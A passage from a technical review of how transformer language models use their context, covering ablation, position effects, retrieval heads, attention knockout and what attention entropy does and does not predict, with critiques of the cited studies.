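O'Connor and Andreas then made the same changes to the context of a model trained on ordinary text. Deleting certain kinds of words now made its predictions much worse, even where the same deletion had removed no usable information in the first experiment. Much of the damage from a deletion can therefore come from how unusual the remaining text is to the model. Xiao and colleagues' removal of a text's first few tokens is a more extreme case, since line breaks could take the place of those tokens.

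Retraining shows what a new model could learn to extract from the changed text, but studying an existing model requires intervening on that model. A natural-looking substitution reduces the risk that the model is reacting to unusual text. Changing "4172" to "5936" in both statements leaves a normal document, and if the model's answer changes to "5936", it must have used at least one of them.

### Moving the fact that answers a question

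In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They varied that passage's position from first to last while keeping the content of the input fixed. Accuracy was usually highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle.

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3 per cent of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage and 56.1 per cent when it received none. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, its accuracy fell below 56.1 per cent. The other passages therefore reduced its accuracy, because a model that ignored every passage would still have scored 56.1 per cent. Versions of the model with a longer context window did no better on inputs that also fitted into the shorter one.

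More than half of the questions could be answered without a passage, so accuracy on this task is an imperfect measure of context use. Liu and colleagues also ran a test in which memorised knowledge could not help. They gave the models up to 300 pairs of random strings and asked for the string paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the relevant pair was in the middle of the context.

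Putting the question both before and after the pairs made retrieval of the strings almost perfect. Under a causal mask, the vectors at the pairs cannot depend on a question that comes later, so putting the question first lets the model compare each pair with the question while processing that pair. The same change barely affected the results with Wikipedia passages.

Transformers do not always show the curve with a dip in the middle. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the fact near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with it in the middle than at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on artificial questions whose answers lay in short segments of inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This greatly reduced the loss in the middle, so at least part of the effect depends on the training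 data.

By 2026, the unmodified Qwen3 models in Ghaddar and colleagues' experiments found nearly every item hidden in texts of up to 32,000 tokens but scored much lower on LongBench. The two scales are not directly comparable, but finding one sentence is a narrow test of context utilisation. Average scores cannot show whether models still use information in the middle of the input less well, and position effects in 2023 models are weak evidence about current ones.

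### How much recent text is enough

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, used truncation to ask how far back a prediction has to look. They defined the minimal context length (MCL) of a token as the smallest number of preceding tokens from which a model predicts it correctly and confidently:

$$\mathrm{MCL}(s \mid t) = \min\{\, l : \text{top prediction from the last } l \text{ tokens} = t,\; p_1 - p_2 \geq 0.2 \,\}.$$

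Here $s$ is the preceding text, $t$ is the token that actually comes next, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

The study used three models, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, and six collections of English text. Three collections contained short documents, which were cut to their first 1,000 tokens. The other three, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, contained documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The study took 100 sequences from each of 100 documents per collection. For each sequence, the window started with the last 32 tokens and grew by 16 tokens at a time, or by 64 for long documents. An attention mask hid the earlier text, so the remaining tokens kept their original position numbers.

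In 75 to 80 per cent of the sequences, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. The pattern held in seven other languages, in mathematical and medical texts, and in computer code. Reducing the required confidence gap from 0.2 to 0.05 did not change it.

These percentages apply only to tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full text. This filter is reasonable because Vakilian and colleagues wanted to study the text, not the model's mistakes. But it also excludes any token that the model got wrong because it failed to use distant evidence. If 60 of 100 tokens passed the filter and 75 per cent of those needed only recent text, that would be 45 of the original 100, and the 40 that failed the filter would be unclassified.

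A single correct token is also a loose criterion, because other plausible continuations may gain or lose probability. Vakilian and colleagues therefore defined a distribution-aware version, DaMCL. It is the shortest window whose predicted distribution lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the full-text distribution. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, r) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t} + \tfrac12 \sum_t r_t \ln\frac{r_t}{q_t}}, \qquad q = \tfrac12(p + r),$$

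which is 0 for identical distributions. DaMCL does not require the actual next token, so it also applies where the model's top prediction is wrong. The table compares the percentages of predictions for which a short window was enough in LLaMA-3-8B.

| Text | Window | By MCL | By DaMCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 tokens | 75.2 | 36.4 |
| News articles | 64 tokens | 80.5 | 45.4 |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens | 78.2 | 31.7 |

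Suppose a model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with the full text, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 with only the last 32 tokens. If the first word is correct, the MCL is 32. The distance between the two distributions is 0.12, so 32 tokens are enough for DaMCL at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.1.

The method of choosing words can increase the distance between the full-text and short-window distributions. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to 0.9 and discards the rest. In the example, it discards the third word with the full text but keeps it with the short window, which raises the distance to 0.28. When Vakilian and colleagues always chose the most likely word, short windows still predominated, even at the stricter threshold. With methods that keep several words, DaMCL values were spread much more evenly.

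At the threshold of 0.1, the distribution of required window lengths had two peaks, one at short windows and one near the full length. This follows partly from the definition, because the full text is always at distance 0 from itself. As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, any prediction that the earliest text changes even slightly therefore requires the full length. The second peak came mainly from shorter sequences. The results support the claim that recent text usually determines the most likely next word, but distant text often still changes the probabilities of the alternatives.

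Neither measure shows that a model ignores the rest of the text. If a name appears both 50 and 3,000 tokens back, the recent mention may be enough to predict it, but a head could still have copied the name from the distant one. Minimal context length mostly describes how much context the text requires, as estimated with a particular model.

Vakilian and colleagues also used the distance between the 32-token and full-text predictions to detect words that depend on text further back. Where the distance was large, they increased the probability of words that the full text had made more likely. On questions about stories, this raised LLaMA-3-8B's F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 24.0 to 32.0 and Qwen2-7B's from 33.6 to 38.5. The models had evidently extracted relevant information from the text further back, but it had too little influence on their output.

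### Removing single claims and resetting stored states

Leave-one-out removal can identify which statement an answer relies on. Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, applied it to 1,412 questions about natural hazards and infrastructure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answered each question using five research abstracts. The researchers then split the abstracts into separate claims and removed one claim at a time. They measured confidence in an answer of $T$ tokens by the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

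$$f = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid \text{question, claims}, y_{<t})\right).$$

Removing a claim lowered this confidence by 1.3 to 1.7 per cent on average. The largest drop was 9.8 per cent and the largest increase was 8.6 per cent. Shomee and colleagues interpret such increases as a sign of distracting or redundant claims.

Removing important claims can produce only a small average drop. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and removing a claim cuts the probability of one crucial number from 0.9 to 0.1. The geometric mean then falls by only 1.1 per cent. The probabilities of later tokens may not fall at all, because they are calculated with the answer so far, including the number, already in the context. Removing a claim also has little effect when another claim repeats it, as with the two statements of the door code.

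GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did not provide the token probabilities that the calculation requires, so Shomee and colleagues used smaller models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The scores measure how much a claim supports the answer using a different model from the one that wrote it, so they cannot establish that GPT-4o or Gemini used the claim.

In a model that reads text in segments, stored keys and values from earlier segments carry the history. Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Piece Training for Symbolic Music Language Models via Full-Horizon Compressed Recurrence*, tested the use of that history by deleting the stored states at a boundary $r$ and letting the model continue. The effect $d$ tokens later is

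$$\Delta \mathrm{NLL}(d) = \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{reset}}(r+d) - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{full}}(r+d),$$

where NLL is the negative log-probability of the actual next token. If the effect is still positive at a large $d$, the model was using information from before the boundary even though it had since read $d$ new tokens.

Two models were trained on piano performances of up to 32,768 tokens. In the first, all 18 layers stored the complete history. In the second, only one layer did, and the rest kept a shorter window. Their perplexities were almost the same, at 5.98 and 5.96, but after a reset at about 8,000 tokens, loss rose by an average of 0.0248 nats in the first model and 0.0097 in the second. The first model depended more on earlier context without predicting any better, a difference that could not be seen from perplexity alone.

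The reset may also make the models predict the opening of a piece, because their memory was empty only at the start of a piece during training. This effect could be stronger in the model with complete histories in every layer than in one that mostly keeps short windows. Replacing the stored states with those of another piece, instead of deleting them, would help to separate the effect of losing relevant history from that of having an empty memory.

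### Retrieval heads

The tests so far treat the model as a whole. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that bring a distant fact into the answer. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model a question that the sentence answered. A head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on a needle token while the model is generating that same token. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, its retrieval score is

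$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and called it a retrieval head if the average was above 0.1. About 3 to 6 per cent of heads qualified, and 45 to 73 per cent scored exactly 0. Twelve heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B copied at least one needle token in every test, while weaker heads were active only for certain words or texts.

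A head's attention could match the output without causing it, so Wu and colleagues also disabled heads. When they disabled the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5 per cent of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads lowered F1 by 9.2 per cent in one setting and 23.1 per cent in another.

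Attention heads partly compensated for one another. When Wu and colleagues disabled only the strongest heads, the models often retrieved part of the needle. If the needle was a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. As they disabled more heads, the models began to invent answers. Testing heads one at a time could therefore miss much of what they do together, as Kim and colleagues found when they blocked single heads in vision-language models.

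The intact models sometimes failed too. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. When it quoted the wrong part of the text, the heads were active but attended to that part.

The score is also 0 for a head that gives 0.5 of its weight to the first token and 0.4 to the correct needle token, even if the needle supplies nearly all the content the head transfers. It also doesn't count heads that carry a fact in a form other than the exact word, such as heads that help to paraphrase or combine statements.

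Base models and their fine-tuned versions had similar retrieval heads, with correlations above 0.8. Correlations between models from different families were below 0.1, which is unsurprising because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same copying criterion to find retrieval heads before optimising them. In Ghaddar and colleagues' comparison, however, a direct search identified the heads that need distant tokens better than a similar score did.

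### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks chosen connections between positions instead of whole heads. To stop the query at position $i$ from attending to position $j$, the researcher sets the attention score to minus infinity before softmax, so that $a_{ij} = 0$. The block can apply to one head, one layer or the whole model. The effect is the change in log-probability defined above, except that the researcher blocks connections instead of removing text.

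Blocking all later positions from attending to token $j$ in every layer has the same effect on them as deleting the token while keeping the other tokens' position numbers. Blocking fewer connections gives more detail. For example, suppose a question follows a sentence that contains the answer. If blocking attention from the question to that sentence changes the output when done in the first 15 layers but not from layer 16 onwards, the information needed for the answer has probably reached the question's tokens by the end of layer 15.

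Information can also reach the last token indirectly. The token might get the door code from the sentence that states it, or from the word "code" in the question, which attended to that sentence in an earlier layer. Blocking only the direct connection may therefore not change the output, even if the model normally uses that connection. DeLise and Cromelin's test with a 512-token memory showed that some models can answer correctly through such indirect routes.

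Knockout can also create unfamiliar inputs. Blocking a position before softmax increases the weights on the other positions, so the output may change because the head now takes more from them. Zeroing the blocked position's contribution after softmax avoids this, but may give the next step an unusually short vector. An effect is more convincing if it appears under both methods.

### How well attention weights predict which context matters

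How well attention weights predict which parts of the context change the output depends on which weights a researcher examines. In Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, the first layer's weights predicted the effect of replacing a word much better than the last layer's did. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, weights helped to rank parts of an image but did not show which heads mattered.

Attention weights are a better guide to which context affects the output in retrieval heads, because Wu and colleagues selected these heads by what they copied and confirmed their importance by disabling them. In these few heads, the position with the largest weight often shows where an answer came from or where retrieval went wrong. Averaging over all heads would weaken this signal, since most never copied from the needle.

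If most predictions need fewer than 100 tokens of recent text, attention distance averaged over all predictions mainly describes cases where distant text makes little difference. A better comparison would measure attention only at the words whose predicted distribution changes substantially when the distant text is hidden, and then block the distant positions with the largest attention weights.

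## What attention entropy predicts, and what changing it does

Researchers have used attention entropy to predict whether an answer is correct, how hard a problem is and how long people take to read a word. Entropy can predict these things without measuring how widely a model integrates information, because it also varies with the length of the text and the weight on an attention sink. For example, it could predict errors even if the model uses the same amount of its input for right and wrong answers.

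### Correct and incorrect answers

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, tested whether attention entropy can identify wrong answers without any training on labelled examples. For each head and token, they computed

$$t_i = 1 - \sum_j a_{ij}^2 = 1 - e^{-H_2},$$

where $H_2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2. The value is 0 when one position has all the weight and approaches 1 as the weight spreads. They averaged it over tokens and heads, and predicted that a higher average would mean a greater chance of error.

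The prediction comes from the derivative of softmax. The derivative of each attention weight with respect to its own score is $a_{ij}(1-a_{ij})$, and these derivatives sum to $t_i$. When $t_i$ is small, a small change in the scores hardly changes the attention row. Ostmeier and colleagues argue that such patterns have stabilised during training, and that answers based on stable patterns are more likely to be right.

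They checked this on five training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2-1B, using 1,000 trivia questions. Between checkpoints, $t$ fell further on the questions whose correct answer gained the most probability. The pooled fall was only 0.0035, which reduces the effective number of positions from 10 to 9.7 when $t$ is near 0.9. There was no matching rise in $t$ on the questions whose correct answer lost the most probability.

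The main test covered five models and five datasets. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The entropy score averaged 0.736, compared with 0.685 for the best of six other scores that need no training. The results varied a lot between models.

| Model | Entropy score | Best other score for that model |
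|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 |

In Llama, the average entropy across heads was almost useless for predicting errors, but a classifier trained on the entropies of individual heads reached 0.879 on trivia questions. Unlike a fixed rule that higher entropy means a likelier error, the classifier could ignore uninformative heads and treat high entropy as a bad sign in one head and a good sign in another. The classifiers averaged 0.867 on the dataset they were trained on but about 0.74 on others, no better than the plain average of all heads.

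Response length could explain part of the success with the Qwen3 models. They generated between 197 and 519 tokens of reasoning on average before answering, while Llama generated none. Longer reasoning gives later tokens more positions to attend to, and a model may well reason for longer about questions it gets wrong. Ostmeier and colleagues also limited responses to 768 tokens on three of the datasets and excluded truncated responses only from the training data. A response cut off before its answer is usually wrong and has the longest context. None of the nine methods they compared used length alone, so it is unclear how much the entropy score adds to length.

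Attention sinks could explain another part. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token, $t$ lies between 0.18 and 0.19 no matter how the head divides the rest. In such heads the score mostly measures the weight on the sink, and it might reflect how many heads are idle. Recomputing the score without the first token would test this.

### Difficult problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared attention entropy with problem difficulty, measured by how many of 14 language models solved each problem. In six models, with 200 problems each, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved. The correlations between entropy and the number of models that solved a problem ranged from −0.41 to −0.48, so the two share 17 to 23 per cent of their variance.

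Usama and Chang took their problems from four benchmarks on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday events, which differ in format as well as difficulty. They used raw entropy, whose maximum rises by 0.69 nats when a prompt doubles in length. If the harder benchmarks also had longer prompts, entropy would correlate with difficulty overall even if the two were unrelated within each benchmark. Calculating normalised entropy for each benchmark separately would remove most of this effect.

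Usama and Chang also propose that diffuse attention makes different models' internal vectors more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of models averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models had solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten had solved. On mathematics problems, similarity was instead lower for hard problems (0.76) than for easy ones (0.89). They suggest that mathematics allows few correct methods, which would make successful models alike, but acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. They describe the entropy analysis as correlational.

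Ghader and Monz's translation network attended more broadly for verbs than for nouns but predicted verbs with smaller errors, so broad attention does not always accompany difficulty.

### Longer answers and growing contexts

As a model writes an answer, each new token can attend to more earlier tokens. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) tracks attention entropy and output entropy during this process in four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, always generating the most likely next token.

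Attention entropy rose in all four models from the first fifth of the answer to the last. Output entropy, the uncertainty about the next token, fell in two models and rose in the other two. The normalised values in the table are estimates, calculated by dividing each attention entropy by $\ln n$, with $n$ taken from the average prompt and answer lengths at the middle of each fifth.

| Model | Attention entropy | Normalised (estimate) | Output entropy |
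|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.45 → 2.12 | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.87 → 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.05 → 2.62 | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 1.77 → 2.05 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.53 → 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.53 → 2.25 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.25 → 0.50 |

The estimates suggest that attention entropy rose mostly because the context got longer as the answers grew, so the heads spread their weight over more positions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the number of visible tokens grows from about 66 to 411, which raises the maximum entropy by 1.83 nats, far more than the observed rise of 0.72. Adeseye and colleagues interpret the rise as increasing diffusion, possibly because later tokens integrate more context, but relative to the maximum, attention became slightly broader only in Llama. It became slightly narrower in Gemma and DeepSeek and stayed about the same in Qwen.

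The split in output entropy does not depend on this correction, because the vocabulary size is constant. The split is consistent with the weak correlation Li and colleagues found between attention entropy and output entropy. By the end of DeepSeek's answers, its output entropy was close to zero, while its raw attention entropy was higher than at the start.

Adeseye and colleagues also associate Gemma's high entropy with more false statements and DeepSeek's low output entropy with more accurate answers. The four models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish a link between entropy and truthfulness. Comparing true and false answers of similar length from the same model would be a better test.

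### Choosing the layer with the highest or lowest entropy

In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) tried choosing both the highest and the lowest attention entropy values. The two choices should have opposite effects if high entropy had a fixed meaning, such as poor grounding or thorough use of the text.

Sakai and colleagues started from DoLa, a method that computes provisional next-token probabilities from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown by the final layer. For each token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. Sakai and colleagues instead picked the layer with the highest or the lowest attention entropy, averaged over its heads. The table gives their scores on TruthfulQA questions with several correct options.

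| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20.6 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 22.4 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 24.8 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.6 | 31.1 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |

Both rules improved on ordinary decoding in every model. The highest-entropy rule did better than the lowest-entropy rule in three models and worse in two, and they tied in one. The average scores over the six models were 32.2 for the highest-entropy rule, 33.1 for the lowest-entropy rule, 31.7 for DoLa and 23.8 for ordinary decoding. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from contrasting the final layer with some earlier layer, rather than from choosing that layer by its entropy. Picking a layer at random from the same candidates would measure how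 much either entropy rule contributes.

Sakai and colleagues used validation to select a range of layers for each method, so the two rules sometimes chose from different layers. In LLaMA-33B, the highest-entropy rule chose from layers 40 to 59 and the lowest-entropy rule from layers 20 to 39. The gains also depended on the test. On TruthfulQA questions with a single correct option, the highest-entropy rule lowered LLaMA-33B's accuracy from 30.4 to 29.0. On a test of factual continuations of Wikipedia text, both rules lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 72.1 to about 71.

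Averaging the heads may also hide differences in what their entropies indicate. In LLaMA-7B, choosing the layer where head 6 had the lowest entropy gave a score of 38.4, compared with 36.8 when all 32 heads were used in the same analysis. Head 6 scored highest in three of five random subsets of the questions, but the subsets came from the same benchmark, so the result may not hold for other text.

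### Learning signals in reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues used attention entropy to decide how much a model should learn from each token. In their reinforcement learning setup, a model writes a solution to a mathematics problem and receives a reward if the final answer is correct. The standard method gives every token in the solution equal weight when updating the model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on selected subsets containing a fifth of the tokens each, and then on all tokens, weighted according to their attention entropy. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

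| Tokens used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 34.4 |
| A random fifth | 33.7 |
| The fifth with the lowest attention entropy | 31.7 |
| The fifth with the highest attention entropy | 22.1 |
| Those with the highest next-token uncertainty | 34.4 |
| All, weighted by attention entropy | 37.2 |

Training on the lowest-entropy tokens was stable, but its best performance was lower. With the highest-entropy tokens, five of eight runs collapsed, for example into very short answers. The other three averaged 35.8, which cannot be compared directly with the other methods' results because it excludes the failed runs. The gradients were consistent with these results. Those from low-entropy tokens initially pointed in much the same direction as the full gradient (cosine similarity of about 0.7), while those from high-entropy tokens were large but changed direction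 more.

The weighted version emphasised low-entropy tokens early in training and high-entropy tokens later. The reverse order gave almost the same average, 36.9, and repeated runs varied by about 0.8 points, so the average gain hardly depends on which tokens are emphasised first. Order mattered more on AIME, the hardest of the benchmarks, where the original schedule scored 9.8 and the reverse 3.8. Assigning the same changing weights to randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the average gain depends on entropy.

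In these experiments, Li and colleagues changed how much each token counted in the loss, but did not set the entropy of the model's attention. The gain therefore shows that sorting tokens by entropy can be useful for training, but not that broader or narrower attention improves reasoning.

It is also uncertain what the sorting reflects. Li and colleagues included the first token when they computed entropy, so some tokens may have low entropy because many heads are idle for them, rather than because they rely on a few relevant places in the text.

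### Human reading times

Psycholinguists study attention entropy for a different reason. In cue-based retrieval theory, a reader uses each new word as a cue to retrieve related items from memory, and similar items interfere with each other and slow the reader down. Ryu and Lewis (2021) compared a transformer's query to such a cue. On this view, diffuse attention corresponds to several candidates competing for retrieval, so higher entropy should predict slower reading.

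Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, tested this on held-out reading data. Their baseline already included surprisal, the negative log-probability GPT-2 gave each word. Adding predictors from GPT-2's attention substantially improved the fit for both eye-tracking and self-paced reading, in which people reveal a text bit by bit.

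The "distance" predictors generally predicted reading times better than the entropy predictor. They measure how much the attention pattern changes from one word to the next, not how far back a head attends. If a head moves all its weight from one word to another, the pattern changes completely but its entropy stays at 0. For self-paced reading, an increase of one standard deviation in a distance predictor corresponded to a difference of up to 6.59 milliseconds in reading time, compared with 2.82 for surprisal. For eye-tracking, surprisal had the larger effect, at 3.81 milliseconds compared with at most 1.05 for the distance predictors.

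Attention patterns thus contain information about reading times that GPT-2's surprisal lacks. Because the result concerns people's behaviour, it cannot show whether GPT-2 uses more context when its attention is diffuse. It also supports the theory that human memory retrieval resembles attention only indirectly, since attention patterns may shift where other features, such as the start of a new phrase, slow readers down.

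*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested Dutch and multilingual models on short stories of the kind that produce "coherence illusions" in people. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The story is incoherent, but the earlier mention of an apple makes it seem more acceptable to people. The models showed a similar effect, with lower surprisal at the final "apple" than when both earlier fruits were pears.

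To find the heads responsible, Takmaz and colleagues then measured each head's attention entropy at the word "again" in a Dutch version of GPT-2 medium and selected the 25 heads whose entropy differed most between the apple and pear versions. Setting the value vectors of these heads to zero changed the surprisal of the final word in every condition except the one where both earlier fruits were pears. They concluded that the heads probably track links between events in the story, including illusory ones.

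However, the selection does not isolate coherence. The model processes "again" before the final "apple", so "apple" cannot affect the attention at "again". Up to "again", both versions are coherent and differ only in whether the second fruit repeats the first, so a difference in entropy could be due to repetition alone.

A simpler explanation of the ablation result is that the removed heads change the probability of any repeated word, which would produce the same pattern without the heads representing coherence. The only condition that ablation left unchanged is also the only one in which "apple" had not appeared earlier. Removing 25 random heads, and separately 25 heads chosen for copying repeated words, would help to distinguish these explanations. Entropy was useful here for finding heads worth testing. Takmaz and colleagues ranked heads by the absolute difference in entropy, so the ranking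 did not depend on whether a head's attention had become broader or narrower.

Takmaz and colleagues found that surprisal predicted how long people looked at the critical words in eye-tracking data. They did not test attention entropy against those data, so their study does not extend Oh and Schuler's test of entropy as a predictor of reading time.

### Training for higher entropy

Changing entropy gives better evidence of cause than only observing it, provided that nothing else relevant changes too. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) made higher entropy part of the training objective for hate-speech classifiers, to try to stop them from reacting to words such as "gay" or "women" without taking the rest of the sentence into account.

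They reasoned that a token with low attention entropy takes in little context, which makes it easier for the classifier to overfit to that token. Their method therefore rewards high entropy during fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \lambda \sum_{l} \bar H_l,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\bar H_l$ is the average attention entropy in layer $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. Unlike many earlier methods, this one needs no list of identity terms. On three English and Italian datasets, BERT models trained this way matched or exceeded the best existing methods on classification and bias measures.

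Comparing models trained with and without the entropy term can show that the term reduces bias, but not that it does so because the model uses more of the context. The term changes the queries and keys, and through them the vectors in earlier layers, while the value vectors and feed-forward networks adapt to these changes. A head could also raise its entropy by spreading weight over positions with nearly identical value vectors, which would add almost no information. Bias might then fall because the identity term has less influence, even if the other words gain none.

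Changing the words around an identity term would help tell these explanations apart. If the model now integrates more context, its prediction should depend more than before on whether the surrounding words are hostile. If it has only learned to ignore the identity term, its prediction should depend on those words about as much as before.

### Entropy collapse and unstable training

Very low attention entropy can also accompany training failures. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked the entropy of attention heads during training on tasks including image classification, translation and speech recognition. When entropy became very low, which they call entropy collapse, the loss often oscillated or diverged.

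Large scores make such low values possible. If one position leads each of the other $n-1$ by $\delta$ before softmax, and the others are tied, the entropy is

$$H = \ln\!\left(1+(n-1)e^{-\delta}\right) + \frac{\delta\,(n-1)e^{-\delta}}{1+(n-1)e^{-\delta}}.$$

With 128 positions, attention entropy is 2.92 nats when one position's score leads all the others by 5, 0.06 when it leads by 10, and about 0.000006 when it leads by 20. Zhai and colleagues prove that the lowest possible entropy falls exponentially as the spectral norm of the score matrix grows, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

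Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\hat W = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W,$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is its spectral norm and $\gamma$ is a learned number. Training can then increase a matrix's overall strength only through $\gamma$. The method prevented entropy collapse and made training more stable, in some cases without the usual gradual increase in the learning rate at the start.

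σReparam applies to all linear layers, including the value matrices and feed-forward networks, so its success does not isolate attention entropy as the cause of instability. Entropy may fall because the weights are growing, while the growth itself destabilises the model. Changing only the softmax temperature would separate the two better.

Ostmeier and colleagues seem to argue the opposite, since they treat low-entropy heads as stable. The two accounts concern different changes. Low entropy makes a head insensitive to small changes in its scores, but if the scores are large, even a modest relative change can move nearly all its attention. Suppose two positions have scores of 10 and 0 in one head, and 100 and 90 in another. Both heads have the same attention weights and an entropy of about 0.0005 nats. If training lowers the larger score in each head by 15 per cent, the first head's scores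 become 8.5 and 0, and it still strongly favours the same position. The second head's scores become 85 and 90, so it switches to the other position.

Dehghani and colleagues (2023) used a narrower remedy in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. Training diverged when attention scores became extremely large and entropy approached 0, so they normalised the queries and keys, which stabilised it. This limits the scores without forcing attention to be broad. With 64 dimensions per head and no further learned scaling, each score can lie between −8 and 8. One position can therefore score 16 higher than all the others, which allows an entropy of less than 0.01 nats over 4,000 positions.

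Models that work well can also have individual heads with low entropy, such as the rigid heads that Xu and colleagues describe in Llama and Qwen. During training, a rapid fall in entropy across many heads, together with growing scores, is probably a better warning sign than any particular low value.

### Contexts encoded in parallel

In other settings, attention entropy can be too high. To save computation, engineers sometimes process several documents separately, so tokens in one document can't attend to those in another. They store each document's keys and values, and let a later question attend to all of them at once. Models trained with ordinary full attention do worse when they receive context this way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, identified unusually high attention entropy as a likely reason.

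Some increase in entropy follows from combining documents that compete equally for attention. If a query gives the same total weight to each of $m$ documents, its entropy is

$$H = \ln m + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} H_k,$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of its attention within document $k$. With eight documents, the first term adds 2.08 nats. The query then draws weight from every document, but if only one contains the answer, seven eighths of the weight goes to the others. Here, high entropy accompanies worse use of the context.

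Zhang and colleagues reduced the entropy either by giving all the documents a shared set of initial tokens to serve as attention sinks or by restricting attention to selected parts of the context. Both methods narrowed the performance gap with ordinary full attention on a range of tasks.

Each remedy changes something besides entropy. Shared initial tokens restore a feature the model relied on during training, and Xiao and colleagues found that models can perform very badly without it. Selecting parts of the context removes distracting text, which can improve an answer regardless of the effect on entropy. Zhang and colleagues' results support using high entropy as a sign of trouble in parallel encoding, but they don't establish whether it causes that trouble.

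*APE* (Yang, Chen and Chen, 2025) combines a shared prefix with a lower softmax temperature and a scaling factor for the attention to the context. Lowering the temperature reduces entropy without removing text or changing the order of a query's attention scores. Varying the temperature alone, with the prefix and documents fixed, would therefore test more directly whether the entropy itself causes the loss of accuracy. But sharper attention would help only if the relevant documents already had the highest scores.

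## Whether an attention map explains a prediction

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, because sensible-looking ones would accompany correct answers, but they would not show which words the model had used. People's ratings of an explanation and their success in using it therefore cannot establish that it is faithful.

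Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention maps are faithful explanations. The first experiments used text classifiers with a single attention layer, and only some of the results carry over to deep transformers.

### The case against attention as explanation

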